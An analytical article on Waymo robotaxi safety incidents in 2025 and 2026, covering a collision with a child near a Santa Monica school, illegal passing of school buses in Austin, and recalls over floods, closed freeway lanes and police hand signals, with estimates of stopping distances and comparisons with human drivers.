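Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The NTSB's preliminary report confirms the initial speed but does not give the speed at impact.

Accounts differ on what hid the girl. In the notice opening its investigation, NHTSA (2026) wrote that she ran from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB, which had video from the robotaxi and a school surveillance camera, describes a queue of stopped vehicles instead. NHTSA also mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. According to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*, police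 said the girl had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the guard.

### The speed limit and the investigations

The speed limit where the car hit her was 25 mph, so 17 mph was legal there. A 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. In *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, Damien Newton argues that the car was probably exceeding the 15 mph limit moments before the crash.

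The car may have been speeding in the 15 mph zone, but the published facts do not establish it. By the estimates below, the girl came into view when the car was about 5 metres past the end of the zone. If the car had been holding a steady 17 mph, it had been speeding. But it had just turned from a stop sign and may still have been accelerating. An ordinary acceleration of 1.2 m/s² would have taken it from 15 mph at the end of the zone to 17 mph when she appeared. The car's recorded speed would show whether it had been speeding, but the NTSB has not published it. Newton also writes that the NTSB concluded the car did not behave recklessly, but the preliminary report contains no such conclusion.

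NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January 2026, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. It is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools, and what happened after the impact. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report from 9 November, mentions this investigation but no outcome. The NTSB is investigating the Santa Monica case too, along with a Waymo car's behavior around a school bus in Austin. It still listed the Santa Monica case as ongoing in April and has not announced a probable cause.

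### Waymo's model of an attentive driver

Waymo wrote that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

The company did not name the model, but the description fits NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"). *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) describes NIEON as a driver who is always attentive and "does not exist in the human population".

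NIEON does not use one fixed reaction time, because in real traffic it is often unclear when the time should start. If the car ahead slows gradually, for example, no single moment marks the start of the hazard. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains Waymo's solution, which is to start timing at the first surprising evidence. A driver expects something, such as an empty lane, and gives up that expectation as evidence against it accumulates. For each type of conflict, Waymo defines what the driver expects at first and what the driver comes to believe instead. Annotators then mark when the surprising evidence begins (T₁) and when it is complete (T₂). The time between them is the ramp-up time, and the model predicts the response time as

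response time = a + b·(T₂ − T₁)

Waymo estimates a and b from recordings of real crashes and near-crashes in which the driver was looking at the road. When a child runs out from behind an SUV, the ramp-up time is short because a driver would realise she is in the way a fraction of a second after first glimpsing her. The model therefore predicts a fast response.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that changing *a* is similar to choosing people who respond faster or slower. The 14 mph figure depends on that choice, and Waymo's statement about the crash does not give the response time Waymo used.

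Once the modelled driver responds, braking builds over about a quarter of a second to a maximum of 8.3 m/s², or 0.85 g. The model also simulates swerving to each side while braking. The braking and swerving limits come mostly from what human drivers do in near-crashes.

### What the simulations found

Scanlon and colleagues, all Waymo employees, compared the company's software with NIEON in the Chandler simulations that Waymo cites alongside its crash record. An outside engineering firm had reconstructed the fatal crashes, which occurred from 2008 to 2017, without knowing who would use the reconstructions. In 39 cases, the software replaced a driver who had to respond to someone else's unexpected action.

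In three of the 39 cases, another vehicle hit the software's car from behind, and the software could not have prevented the crash. In 20, the software avoided the crash without any emergency manoeuvre, for example by keeping to the speed limit or slowing early. The remaining 16 required hard braking or swerving. The software avoided 12 of these collisions and NIEON 10. The software reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for NIEON.

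The two extra collisions that the software avoided were at junctions. Scanlon and colleagues attribute its advantage mainly to responding earlier. NIEON, the modelled driver, had not begun to brake or swerve before impact in three of the six collisions it failed to avoid. But the software and NIEON both avoided every collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, so these simulations provide no evidence that Waymo's software is better than an attentive human at avoiding people on foot. Sixteen cases are also too few to conclude much from a difference of two.

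A more important limitation for Santa Monica is that NIEON starts each conflict at the speed and position that Waymo's software chose. In one of the Chandler cases, this gave the modelled driver a slightly higher risk of serious injury than the original human driver, who had approached more slowly. Scanlon and colleagues state that the model does not cover "managing occlusions", which includes slowing down where somebody may be hidden. Waymo's comparison therefore shows how an attentive human would have responded at 17 mph, but not whether such a driver would have been going that fast.

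### Reaction time and approach speed

The figures in this part are new calculations, not Waymo's or the NTSB's. They assume braking at 0.8 g and an impact speed of exactly 6 mph.

A car needs 3.2 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph, and 1.2 metres to slow from 17 to 14. The robotaxi therefore started braking about 2 metres earlier than Waymo's modelled human would have, a distance a car covers in 0.27 seconds at 17 mph. If braking force built up gradually in both cases, as it does in NIEON, the difference would be 0.25 seconds. A fairly small difference in reaction time can explain the whole gap between 6 and 14 mph.

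If the robotaxi took half a second to react, as Schoettle assumed for a computer, it was about 7 metres from the point of impact when the girl came into view. The human driver in Waymo's model would then have reacted in about 0.77 seconds, less than half the 1.6 seconds that Schoettle assumed for a human. A driver who took 1.6 seconds would have hit her at 17 mph, before starting to brake.

The table gives the impact speed for other approach speeds, keeping the distance at 7 metres:

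| Approach speed | Computer (0.5 seconds) | Attentive human (0.77 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 13 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 9 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 20 mph | 14 mph | 20 mph |
| 25 mph | 23 mph | 25 mph |

At 15 mph, the limit that had applied 12 metres earlier, the robotaxi would have stopped in time. This holds whatever reaction time or braking strength is assumed, because a car needs less distance to stop from 15 mph than to slow from 17 mph to 6, as the robotaxi did. At 25 mph, the limit where the crash happened, even the robotaxi would have hit the girl at about 23 mph. An attentive human driving at 13 mph would have stopped in time, doing better than the robotaxi did at 17 mph.

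The table is a simplification, since a slower car would have been somewhere else when the girl ran out. It also treats her as standing still in the car's path, but she had almost crossed it, so a car that arrived slightly later might have missed her without stopping.

The robotaxi's quick reaction probably made the collision much less severe. Its sensing range made no difference, because the girl was hidden until she was a few metres away. A slightly lower approach speed could have prevented the collision.

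### Whether a careful driver would have slowed down

*Better Than Whom?* (2026), from the newsletter Changing Lanes, sets out two ways to judge the crash. Compared with an average driver, or even an attentive one, the robotaxi did well because it braked sooner. Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for decades, prefers to compare it with a "careful and competent" driver who adapts to the surroundings. According to the newsletter, such a driver would expect a child to run out during a chaotic school drop-off and would slow down beforehand.

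Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco defended the robotaxi in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. He said that Waymo's cars follow the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl more. The table supports the second point. The robotaxi was travelling 8 mph below the limit when she appeared, although that may be only because it was still accelerating after the turn.

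Changing Lanes favours the stricter standard but raises several objections to it. Two professional drivers may pass the same school at different speeds without either being careless. Courts can decide after a crash whether a person drove reasonably, but a developer has to program the car's behaviour in advance. If every crash counts as proof that the car should have gone more slowly, no automated vehicle can be cleared of blame. Companies might respond by avoiding busy streets. A stricter standard could also delay robotaxis that are already safer than the average driver. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than its human benchmark.

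The objection about hindsight is weak here because the robotaxi had just stopped outside the school, and the time of day, the queue and the children were all apparent before the girl ran out. Driving at 13 mph instead of 17 would have added only about two seconds over 50 metres, and the car had no passengers to delay. The objection about companies avoiding busy streets is stronger, because a vague duty of care leaves them unsure what they must do. Changing Lanes proposes firm rules for places where the danger is obvious, such as school zones during operating hours. Elsewhere, companies would have to disclose what the car perceived and how it responded, and regulators would state in advance that a bad outcome does not by itself prove fault.

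It is uncertain how fast a careful driver would have gone. Measuring human drivers' speeds on 24th Street at drop-off time would help, though the average driver there may not be careful.

A newer model, ReD (Reference Driver), might also help. Waymo developed it with Delft University of Technology and introduced it in June 2026 (Waymo, 2026). NIEON mainly represents when a driver reacts, while ReD also simulates how a driver handles uncertainty about what others will do and chooses a manoeuvre. According to Waymo, ReD can represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict entirely. It does not need people to annotate each case. Waymo's announcement does not apply ReD to the Santa Monica case.

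Schumann, Engström and colleagues published the research behind ReD in *Nature Communications* as *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2026). Its preprint, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), discloses that four of the seven authors worked for Waymo and that Waymo funded part of the university's research. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so independent researchers could test what approach speed the model produces for Santa Monica, but they would need a detailed reconstruction of the scene, which neither Waymo nor the NTSB has published.

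### Slowing down for what may be hidden

Planning software can allow for people it cannot detect. *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier methods that place "virtual obstacles" in the areas a car cannot see. For example, the software can assume there is a pedestrian behind each stopped vehicle and calculate every place that person could reach in the next few seconds. It then chooses a speed at which the car could still stop in time.

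It is difficult to decide how likely it is that a pedestrian is hidden from view. To stop for somebody who appears 3 metres ahead, a car with a half-second reaction time must be going no faster than about 9 mph. If a robotaxi always allowed for this, it would have to drive that slowly on every street lined with parked cars, and drivers behind might overtake it dangerously. If it never did, it would pass parked cars as fast outside a school at drop-off time as it would at midnight.

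The software therefore needs to use context. A school, a crossing guard or an open car door makes a hidden child more likely. Recognising these things helps even while the child is out of sight, provided the software connects them with the possibility that somebody will run out. Maps and school timetables could provide some of the same information.

A car can also gain time by keeping further from a row of stopped vehicles, because its sensors can see into the gaps sooner and a person has further to run before reaching its path. At 3 metres per second, an extra half-metre takes about 0.17 seconds to cross, which is more than half of the 0.27-second difference between the robotaxi and Waymo's modelled human. The car can move over only if there is room on the other side.

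### Sharing what other sensors detect

Vehicles and roadside sensors can also share what they detect by radio (cooperative perception). This could have helped in Santa Monica, where the school's surveillance camera recorded the events. Under the assumptions used above, the robotaxi needed about half a metre more to stop, so a warning 0.06 seconds before the girl came into view would have been enough if the car had acted on it as quickly as it did on its own sensor data.

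Wang and colleagues, at Tsinghua University, studied how many vehicles would have to share data to reduce the danger from occlusion. They used recordings of real traffic from two datasets, SIND, which covers urban junctions, and the Waymo Open Dataset, which covers city streets. For each pair of road users, they calculated when something blocked the view between them and how dangerous the situation was at each moment. The danger has a weight

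P = min(1, k·Δv/d²)

where Δv is the relative speed of the two road users and d is the distance between them. The coefficient k depends on how they are moving, for example whether one is stationary or whether their paths may cross. P is zero whenever the view is clear.

They then added up P over each period of blocked view and took the highest total that any other road user caused. They call the result the Risk of Tracking Loss and measure it in milliseconds. A value of 100 milliseconds could mean 100 milliseconds at maximum danger or a longer period at lower danger. They class values below 50 milliseconds as low risk and values above 200 as high.

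When only equipped vehicles could send and receive warnings, between 75 and 90 per cent of vehicles had to be equipped before the risk fell substantially. One reason is that if half of all vehicles are equipped, both vehicles are equipped in only a quarter of pairs.

Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a system in which vehicles that cannot share their own data can still receive warnings. It reduced the risk more with 25 per cent of vehicles sending data than the first system did with 75 per cent. Raising the proportion above 50 per cent brought little further benefit.

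In Santa Monica, the girl's own vehicle and the Suburban were best placed to detect her. If a quarter of all vehicles could send warnings, there would be about a 44 per cent chance that at least one of those two could, rising to 75 per cent if half of all vehicles could. A fixed sensor outside the school would not depend on which cars were there, and schools are an obvious place for one because children cross between stopped cars there at predictable times.

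The study's results are upper limits on the benefit because Wang and colleagues assumed that a road user who can see another has enough information and skill to avoid a conflict. In their analysis, a successful warning therefore removes all of the risk. But in the Uber crash, the car detected a person and still hit her. Wang and colleagues also measured danger with a score and did not calculate how many collisions the warnings would prevent.

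Real warnings also have to arrive quickly, give accurate positions and come from a trustworthy sender. The software then has to select which ones to act on. Dozens of children get out of cars outside a school every morning, and most walk to the pavement. A robotaxi could not brake hard for each of them, but one that slowed to 13 mph at the first warning would have time to stop for the child who ran.

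## Stopped school buses that Waymo vehicles passed

In Santa Monica, the robotaxi's software had to estimate how likely it was that the queue of cars hid a child. Around a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out (a stop sign that swings out from the side), the law makes that estimate unnecessary by requiring drivers to stop and stay stopped until the signals end. Passing such a bus is illegal in all 50 states, according to The Verge Today, though states differ on details such as whether oncoming traffic on a divided road must stop.

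The rule protects children the driver cannot see yet. A bus hides a child crossing in front of it from cars coming up behind, and a child crossing behind it from oncoming cars. Suppose a car passes 1.2 metres from the bus, and a child running at 3 metres per second comes into view at the edge of the bus. The child reaches the car's path in 0.4 seconds, before a computer that needs half a second to react has begun to brake. At 20 mph the car would travel almost 10 metres before it stopped.

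### Why the cars drove on

On 10 December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because the vehicles could pass stopped school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes vehicles that slowed or stopped for a bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

The cause was a feature meant to keep Waymo's cars out of the way of priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. If the software calculated that a waiting car might be blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, the car could move off to clear the way. Waymo had used this feature before without the problem. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes misidentified a waiting car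 as being in the way.

In these cases the car detected the bus and responded to it, then failed in prediction and planning. A better prediction would have helped, but the car should not have needed one, because a bus with its stop arm out is not about to leave and the law requires other drivers to wait even if they are blocking it. Waymo's update therefore prioritizes staying stopped for a bus with active signals over getting out of another vehicle's way.

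The earliest case that Waymo traced to this fault happened on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove past the stop arm. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car approached a stopped bus from a side street on the bus's right. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October and thought there had probably been other cases, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

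Waymo's explanation may not cover every case. The recall report lists 12 citations related to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025. But the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) had counted 19 violations by then, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, so at least seven are missing from Waymo's list. Waymo may not have received or matched every citation, but the cars may also have had another fault.

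In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Philip Koopman argues that there was another fault. He writes that in many of the videos the car does not visibly stop or slow down, and in at least one it stops only when it is almost past the bus. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, also said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that some cars did not stop. A car that never slows may have failed to recognise the signals, or recognised them too late. Waymo later collected data with the district on different light patterns and conditions, which suggests that its engineers considered recognition part of the problem.

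### What working sensors could prevent

Waymo acknowledged in its recall report that driving past a stopped bus may carry a higher risk of collision than waiting. It also said that no collisions occurred and that the sensors designed to detect and avoid pedestrians "remained fully functional" as the cars went past.

A robotaxi with lidar and a half-second reaction time is less likely to hit a child it can see than a driver looking at a phone is. *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from Austin ISD to Waymo, describes a car that drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The car's sensors had probably detected that student, but they could not have detected a second child hidden behind the bus, and the law requires drivers to wait for that child too.

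The absence of collisions is weak evidence that the passes were safe. Even at an unacceptable rate of one collision per 50 passes, 24 passes would end without a collision about 60 per cent of the time. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses thousands of times a year in Austin, and most of those passes hurt nobody.

### Violations after the update

Waymo installed the update in stages between 5 and 17 November 2025. On 5 November it wrote to Austin ISD that software updates were in place to resolve the issue. The district replied on 20 November that five of the 19 violations had happened since that letter. Those five show that Waymo's assurance was premature, but they don't show that the update failed. The last of them was on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the update, so the cars involved may still have been running the old software.

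Later cases are better evidence that it did not fully work. On 1 December a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to a district official in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. In early December Hafezizadeh lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes, and the company tested two of its cars there for four hours. Two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the district's total had reached 24 violations.

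There were five violations in the two months after 14 November, or about 0.6 a week, compared with 1.5 a week before. Schools were closed for part of those two months, so the true improvement was smaller than the drop in these weekly rates.

The recall report shows that the November update and the December recall were the same fix, since Waymo had installed the remedy on every affected car before it filed the recall. Koopman counts them as two failed fixes. The cars did keep passing buses after Waymo said, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), that it believed they now did better than human drivers in this situation.

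### A wrong answer from a remote agent

In the best-documented case, an empty Waymo car passed a stopped school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reconstructs the event from video. The weather was clear, and the road has two lanes in each direction with no divider. The westbound bus had stopped in the right lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop for it.

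Three human drivers then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, the staff who advise Waymo's cars from a distance. While it waited for an answer, a fourth human driver passed the bus in the lane to the car's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

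Before it requested help, the software correctly detected the bus, stopped when other drivers did not, and identified that the bus's signals might be active. The mistake was made by the human agent who answered the request, whose job, like that of the operator in Uber's test car, was to catch the software's errors. The NTSB has not said why the agent answered incorrectly. A poor view, a delayed picture, haste or bad training could each explain it, and each would need a different remedy.

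Waymo's design also contributed, because one wrong answer was enough to send the car past the bus. The car should need strong evidence before it moves, since waiting for a school bus usually takes a minute or so and passing one wrongly could kill a child. It could have waited until its own cameras showed the arm folding back, or asked a second agent. Five weeks earlier, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had asked Waymo about the role of remote assistance and the criteria the software or a remote agent uses to decide that a car may proceed.

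The NTSB is also examining the other Austin cases, including one on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route. According to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*, the NTSB later added a 25 March pass to its investigation. The board has not announced a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Investigators have so far published details of a remote agent's role only for the 12 January pass, so it is unknown how many of the others involved remote staff.

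### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had fixed the problem. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the filing, in which the agency refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and says most occurred after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update. NHTSA will look for the causes of those later incidents, and the query could lead to a new or wider recall.

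NHTSA keeps the total confidential, but it is probably larger than the school districts' published counts suggest. Claims Journal reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, and all 19 in Austin happened before the update was complete. If NHTSA included those 19, it must have identified at least 20 later incidents for the later ones to be a majority, far more than the five that Austin had added by mid-January.

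The update may have reduced how often the cars passed stopped buses, even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo replaced it, while almost a year passed between the update and the query. Even if the cars passed buses only a quarter as often after the update, about half of all incidents could fall in the later period. To measure the update's effect, NHTSA would need the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped bus, before and after.

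Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its vehicles' performance around school buses and had received no citations since March. It said it would answer NHTSA's questions and welcomed further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

Eight months without a citation is encouraging, but schools were closed for much of the summer, and a violation can lead to a citation only if someone records it. Austin has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024, but Koopman writes that the reports from Atlanta depend on people who happen to catch a robotaxi passing a stopped bus. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented incidents, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many of its buses have cameras.

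### Comparison with human drivers

Human drivers often pass stopped school buses. Five did so on East Oltorf Street within moments of each other. Hafezizadeh said Austin's buses used to record 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year and now record a little over 7,000.

Koopman used these figures for a rough comparison with human drivers. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin and 24 violations, or 12 per 100 cars. He estimated about one violation per 100 cars for human drivers, which would make Waymo's record roughly ten times worse.

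But a robotaxi drives much more than a private car, so it meets more buses. When NHTSA opened its first investigation, it estimated that Waymo had 2,000 cars, which would mean each drove about 1,000 miles a week. A typical American car drives a little over 200. Adjusting for distance reduces the gap from about ten times to two or three. If the 7,000 human violations cover a full year, the gap is around five times, because Waymo's 24 happened in five months. The adjusted figure is still uncertain, since robotaxis may drive more than other cars near schools, or more at night when no school buses are running.

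Judging by these numbers, Waymo's cars were probably worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses in late 2025, though by less than Koopman suggests. Waymo's safety board reviewed human passing rates before deciding on the recall, but the recall report does not give them. The best measure would be the share of encounters with a stopped bus in which the driver passes it. NHTSA has asked Waymo how many times each of its cars encountered a stopped bus, and someone could count human drivers' encounters from bus camera footage by including the cars that stopped.

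Koopman also points out that about 98 per cent of the human drivers Austin ticketed in the first semester did not receive a second ticket. Waymo's fleet kept repeating the offence. The comparison is a little unfair, because a fleet of 200 robotaxis meets far more buses than one driver does. But fines are unlikely to change the company's behaviour, since Waymo's tickets were $300 each and even 24 of them would total only $7,200.

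### Whether Waymo should have paused

Austin ISD asked Waymo in November 2025 to stop driving between 5:20 and 9:30 a.m. and between 3 and 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later, in an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA's Tanya Topka asked Waymo whether it would comply. Waymo refused, and told a local television station that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers.

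That argument deserves some weight, since many of the passengers would have travelled in human-driven cars instead. A pause on school days would have removed roughly 50,000 robotaxi miles a week from Austin's streets. Judging by Waymo's crash record, human drivers covering the same distance would have had one or two more injury crashes over ten weeks, probably minor. The pause would also have prevented perhaps ten illegal passes, each with a small but unknown chance of killing a child. These estimates are too rough to show whether a pause would have been safer.

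Koopman suggests several measures Waymo could have taken short of a pause, such as avoiding bus stops at their scheduled times, which school districts publish, or putting a human safety driver in cars that operate near school buses. Another is to treat every stopped school bus as if children were getting on or off, whatever its lights show. A car following that rule would sometimes wait for an empty or broken-down bus, and would eventually need permission to move. But it would only have to recognise a school bus, which is large, yellow and much easier to identify than a flashing light in low sun.

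## Closed lanes, floods and police hand signals

School buses show the same signals wherever they stop, but floods, roadworks and police officers directing traffic vary much more, and they usually change a road for only a few hours or days. In 2026 Waymo issued four recalls because its cars responded wrongly to such changes. Some cars missed cues such as signs or rows of cones, while others detected them and drove on anyway.

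| Recall | Vehicles | Cue | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods (May) | 3,791 | Water across the lane | Detected it, slowed down and drove on |
| Construction zones (June) | 3,871 | Ramp closure signs in Phoenix | Did not recognise them |
| | | Cones near San Francisco | Did not recognise the closure, gave other hazards priority, or both |
| Closed lanes (November) | 4,488 | Closed freeway lanes | Entered them and kept driving |
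| Hand signals (November) | 4,488 | An officer's signal to stop | Stopped, then sometimes moved off too early |

### Flood water on a faster road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the car detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and drove on.

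The car had recognised the danger well enough that it should have stopped, so the failure was in planning. Waymo says the fault occurs on faster roads. One possible reason, which Waymo has not confirmed, is that stopping on a fast road risks a rear-end collision, so the software may have required stronger evidence of deep water before stopping there. Slowing down was a sensible first response to uncertainty, but the car then entered the water without resolving it.

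The depth of a flood is hard to measure from a car. Still water reflects most of a lidar beam that hits it at a shallow angle away from the sensor, and a camera may record little except the reflection of the sky. Human drivers judge depth from clues such as a submerged kerb or the wheels of the car ahead. Software could in principle do better with a map that records the height of the road. Standing water is level, so if the sensors can locate its edge, the depth at the lowest point is the height of the edge minus the height of the road at that point. If the difference is 30 centimetres, the water is deep enough to float many cars. The method would fail if the flood had washed part of the road away.

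Waymo responded on the same day by restricting when and where its cars could drive, through weather-related controls and map changes. These restrictions make a car less likely to encounter a flooded fast road, but do not change how it responds to one. A car could still drive into water from a burst main on a dry day. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

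### Ramp signs and cones

Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the cars did not recognise the signs. Road crews had planned these closures in advance, so Waymo could have kept its cars away without relying on the sensors. The company restricted freeway driving until it introduced measures to make the cars more aware of closures.

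On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, told a local television station that the car "started freaking out" where the lanes merged, then accelerated to about 70 mph (113 km/h) in the construction lane (The Washington Times, 2026). Nobody answered when Slade and his fiancee tried to get help. The car eventually left the freeway and stopped in a residential neighbourhood. At 70 mph, a car with a half-second reaction time needs about 78 metres to stop on a dry road.

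Crews leave gaps between cones that are large enough for a car to drive through. Federal guidance allows up to 130 feet (40 metres) between cones along a closed lane where the speed limit is 65 mph. Software that treats each cone as a separate obstacle will classify the gap as clear road, so it has to recognise the whole row as a boundary. An empty closed lane can also look like the safest place to go when traffic is merging from the side, which may be why the software gave the other hazards more weight than the cones. Waymo has not said what those hazards were.

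Waymo stopped freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on a recall on 8 June. It began installing an update on 16 June, started returning cars to freeways on 25 June and finished the installation on 29 June. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) was published on 29 July, so the return was probably gradual.

Waymo's update improves recognition of construction zones and gives them more weight relative to other hazards. It also makes the car slow down when it detects that it may be in one. Slowing to 30 mph would cut the stopping distance from 78 metres to 18. Waymo also improved how it identifies planned closures and made its remote staff better able to help a car that has entered one.

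Five of the six Phoenix entries happened on one day, and all seven Bay Area entries happened on 18 May. The cars repeated one another's mistake, as two did with the towed pickup in 2023. A fleet operator can limit the harm by routing its other cars away from a closed lane once one has entered it, which a human driver who makes the same mistake cannot do for other drivers. In the Bay Area, either the cars arrived too close together for this to work or Waymo reacted too slowly.

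### Closed lanes again, and California's ban

The update did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* uses information from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to describe incidents near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, which were probably the three on 9 November.

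According to Rivers, a Waymo car tried a day later to overtake police who were running a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder before they blocked its way. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that in this manoeuvre, also called a traffic break, a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes. Drivers are meant to stay behind it while crews clear debris or deal with a crash further on.

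No sign or cone marks a traffic break, so drivers have to infer from the patrol car's movement that they must not pass. A planner that treated the patrol car as an erratic slow vehicle would look for a gap to pass it. The June update improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only where the automated car detects that it may be in a construction zone, so the improvement may not have applied here.

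The DMV, which issues permits for automated vehicles in California, then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported the order on 17 November. The department said it acted because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, where they endangered workers. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had been using them in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

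Waymo filed the closed-lane recall on 19 November. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo says that in unusual circumstances a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, and that it is still working on a remedy. By early December 2026, the company had not announced a remedy or a date for returning to freeways.

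Waymo's statement does not make clear whether the cars missed the closures or detected them but prioritized something else. It does point to two mistakes, entering the lane and then continuing to drive in it. Once inside, a car should soon have more evidence of a closure, such as parked machinery, workers and a lack of other traffic. The June update was supposed to make it slow down at that point. Either the software still did not identify a possible closure, or it did but found no safe way to stop or leave.

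As with the school buses, we cannot tell whether the update made such mistakes rarer without knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly before and after it.

Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, but there were only 11, so the true risk could be as high as one collision in every four entries. At that rate, 11 entries would still pass without a collision about 5 per cent of the time. The cars' lidar should detect a worker standing in the open, but not one who steps out from behind a parked truck.

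The headline of *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) contrasts the ban with the company's crash record. The two are consistent, because the record excludes freeways and counts only crashes.

The ban's drawback is that it moves trips onto streets with junctions and pedestrians, where human drivers generally have more crashes per mile than on freeways. Hogan doubts that the roadblock incident would have ended badly, since Waymo's cars are good at avoiding collisions, but supports the pause because even a small chance of a runaway robotaxi is unacceptable. The pause seems right while the cause is unknown, because construction workers rely on closed lanes staying empty and the June update had already failed to keep Waymo's cars out of them.

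### An officer out of sight

The hand-signal recall concerns cars that stop correctly for a police officer but then fail to stay stopped. 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a summary of NHTSA's notice, adds that the car could enter the junction without permission. Claims Journal reports that the recall came after a collision in which a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer. The car probably moved off because it could no longer see the officer who had told it to wait. The school bus recall that NHTSA published in 2025 also involved cars that stopped and then set off too early.

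To read a hand signal, the software first has to pick out the person directing traffic from everyone else at the junction, using clues such as a uniform, a reflective vest or a position in the middle of the road. It then locates the person's joints, as Waymo's pose software does, and follows them over time. A single image is often not enough, because a raised forearm can be part of a signal to stop or of a wave that means "come on". At 20 images a second, a one-second wave gives the software 20 arm positions to compare with examples from its training.

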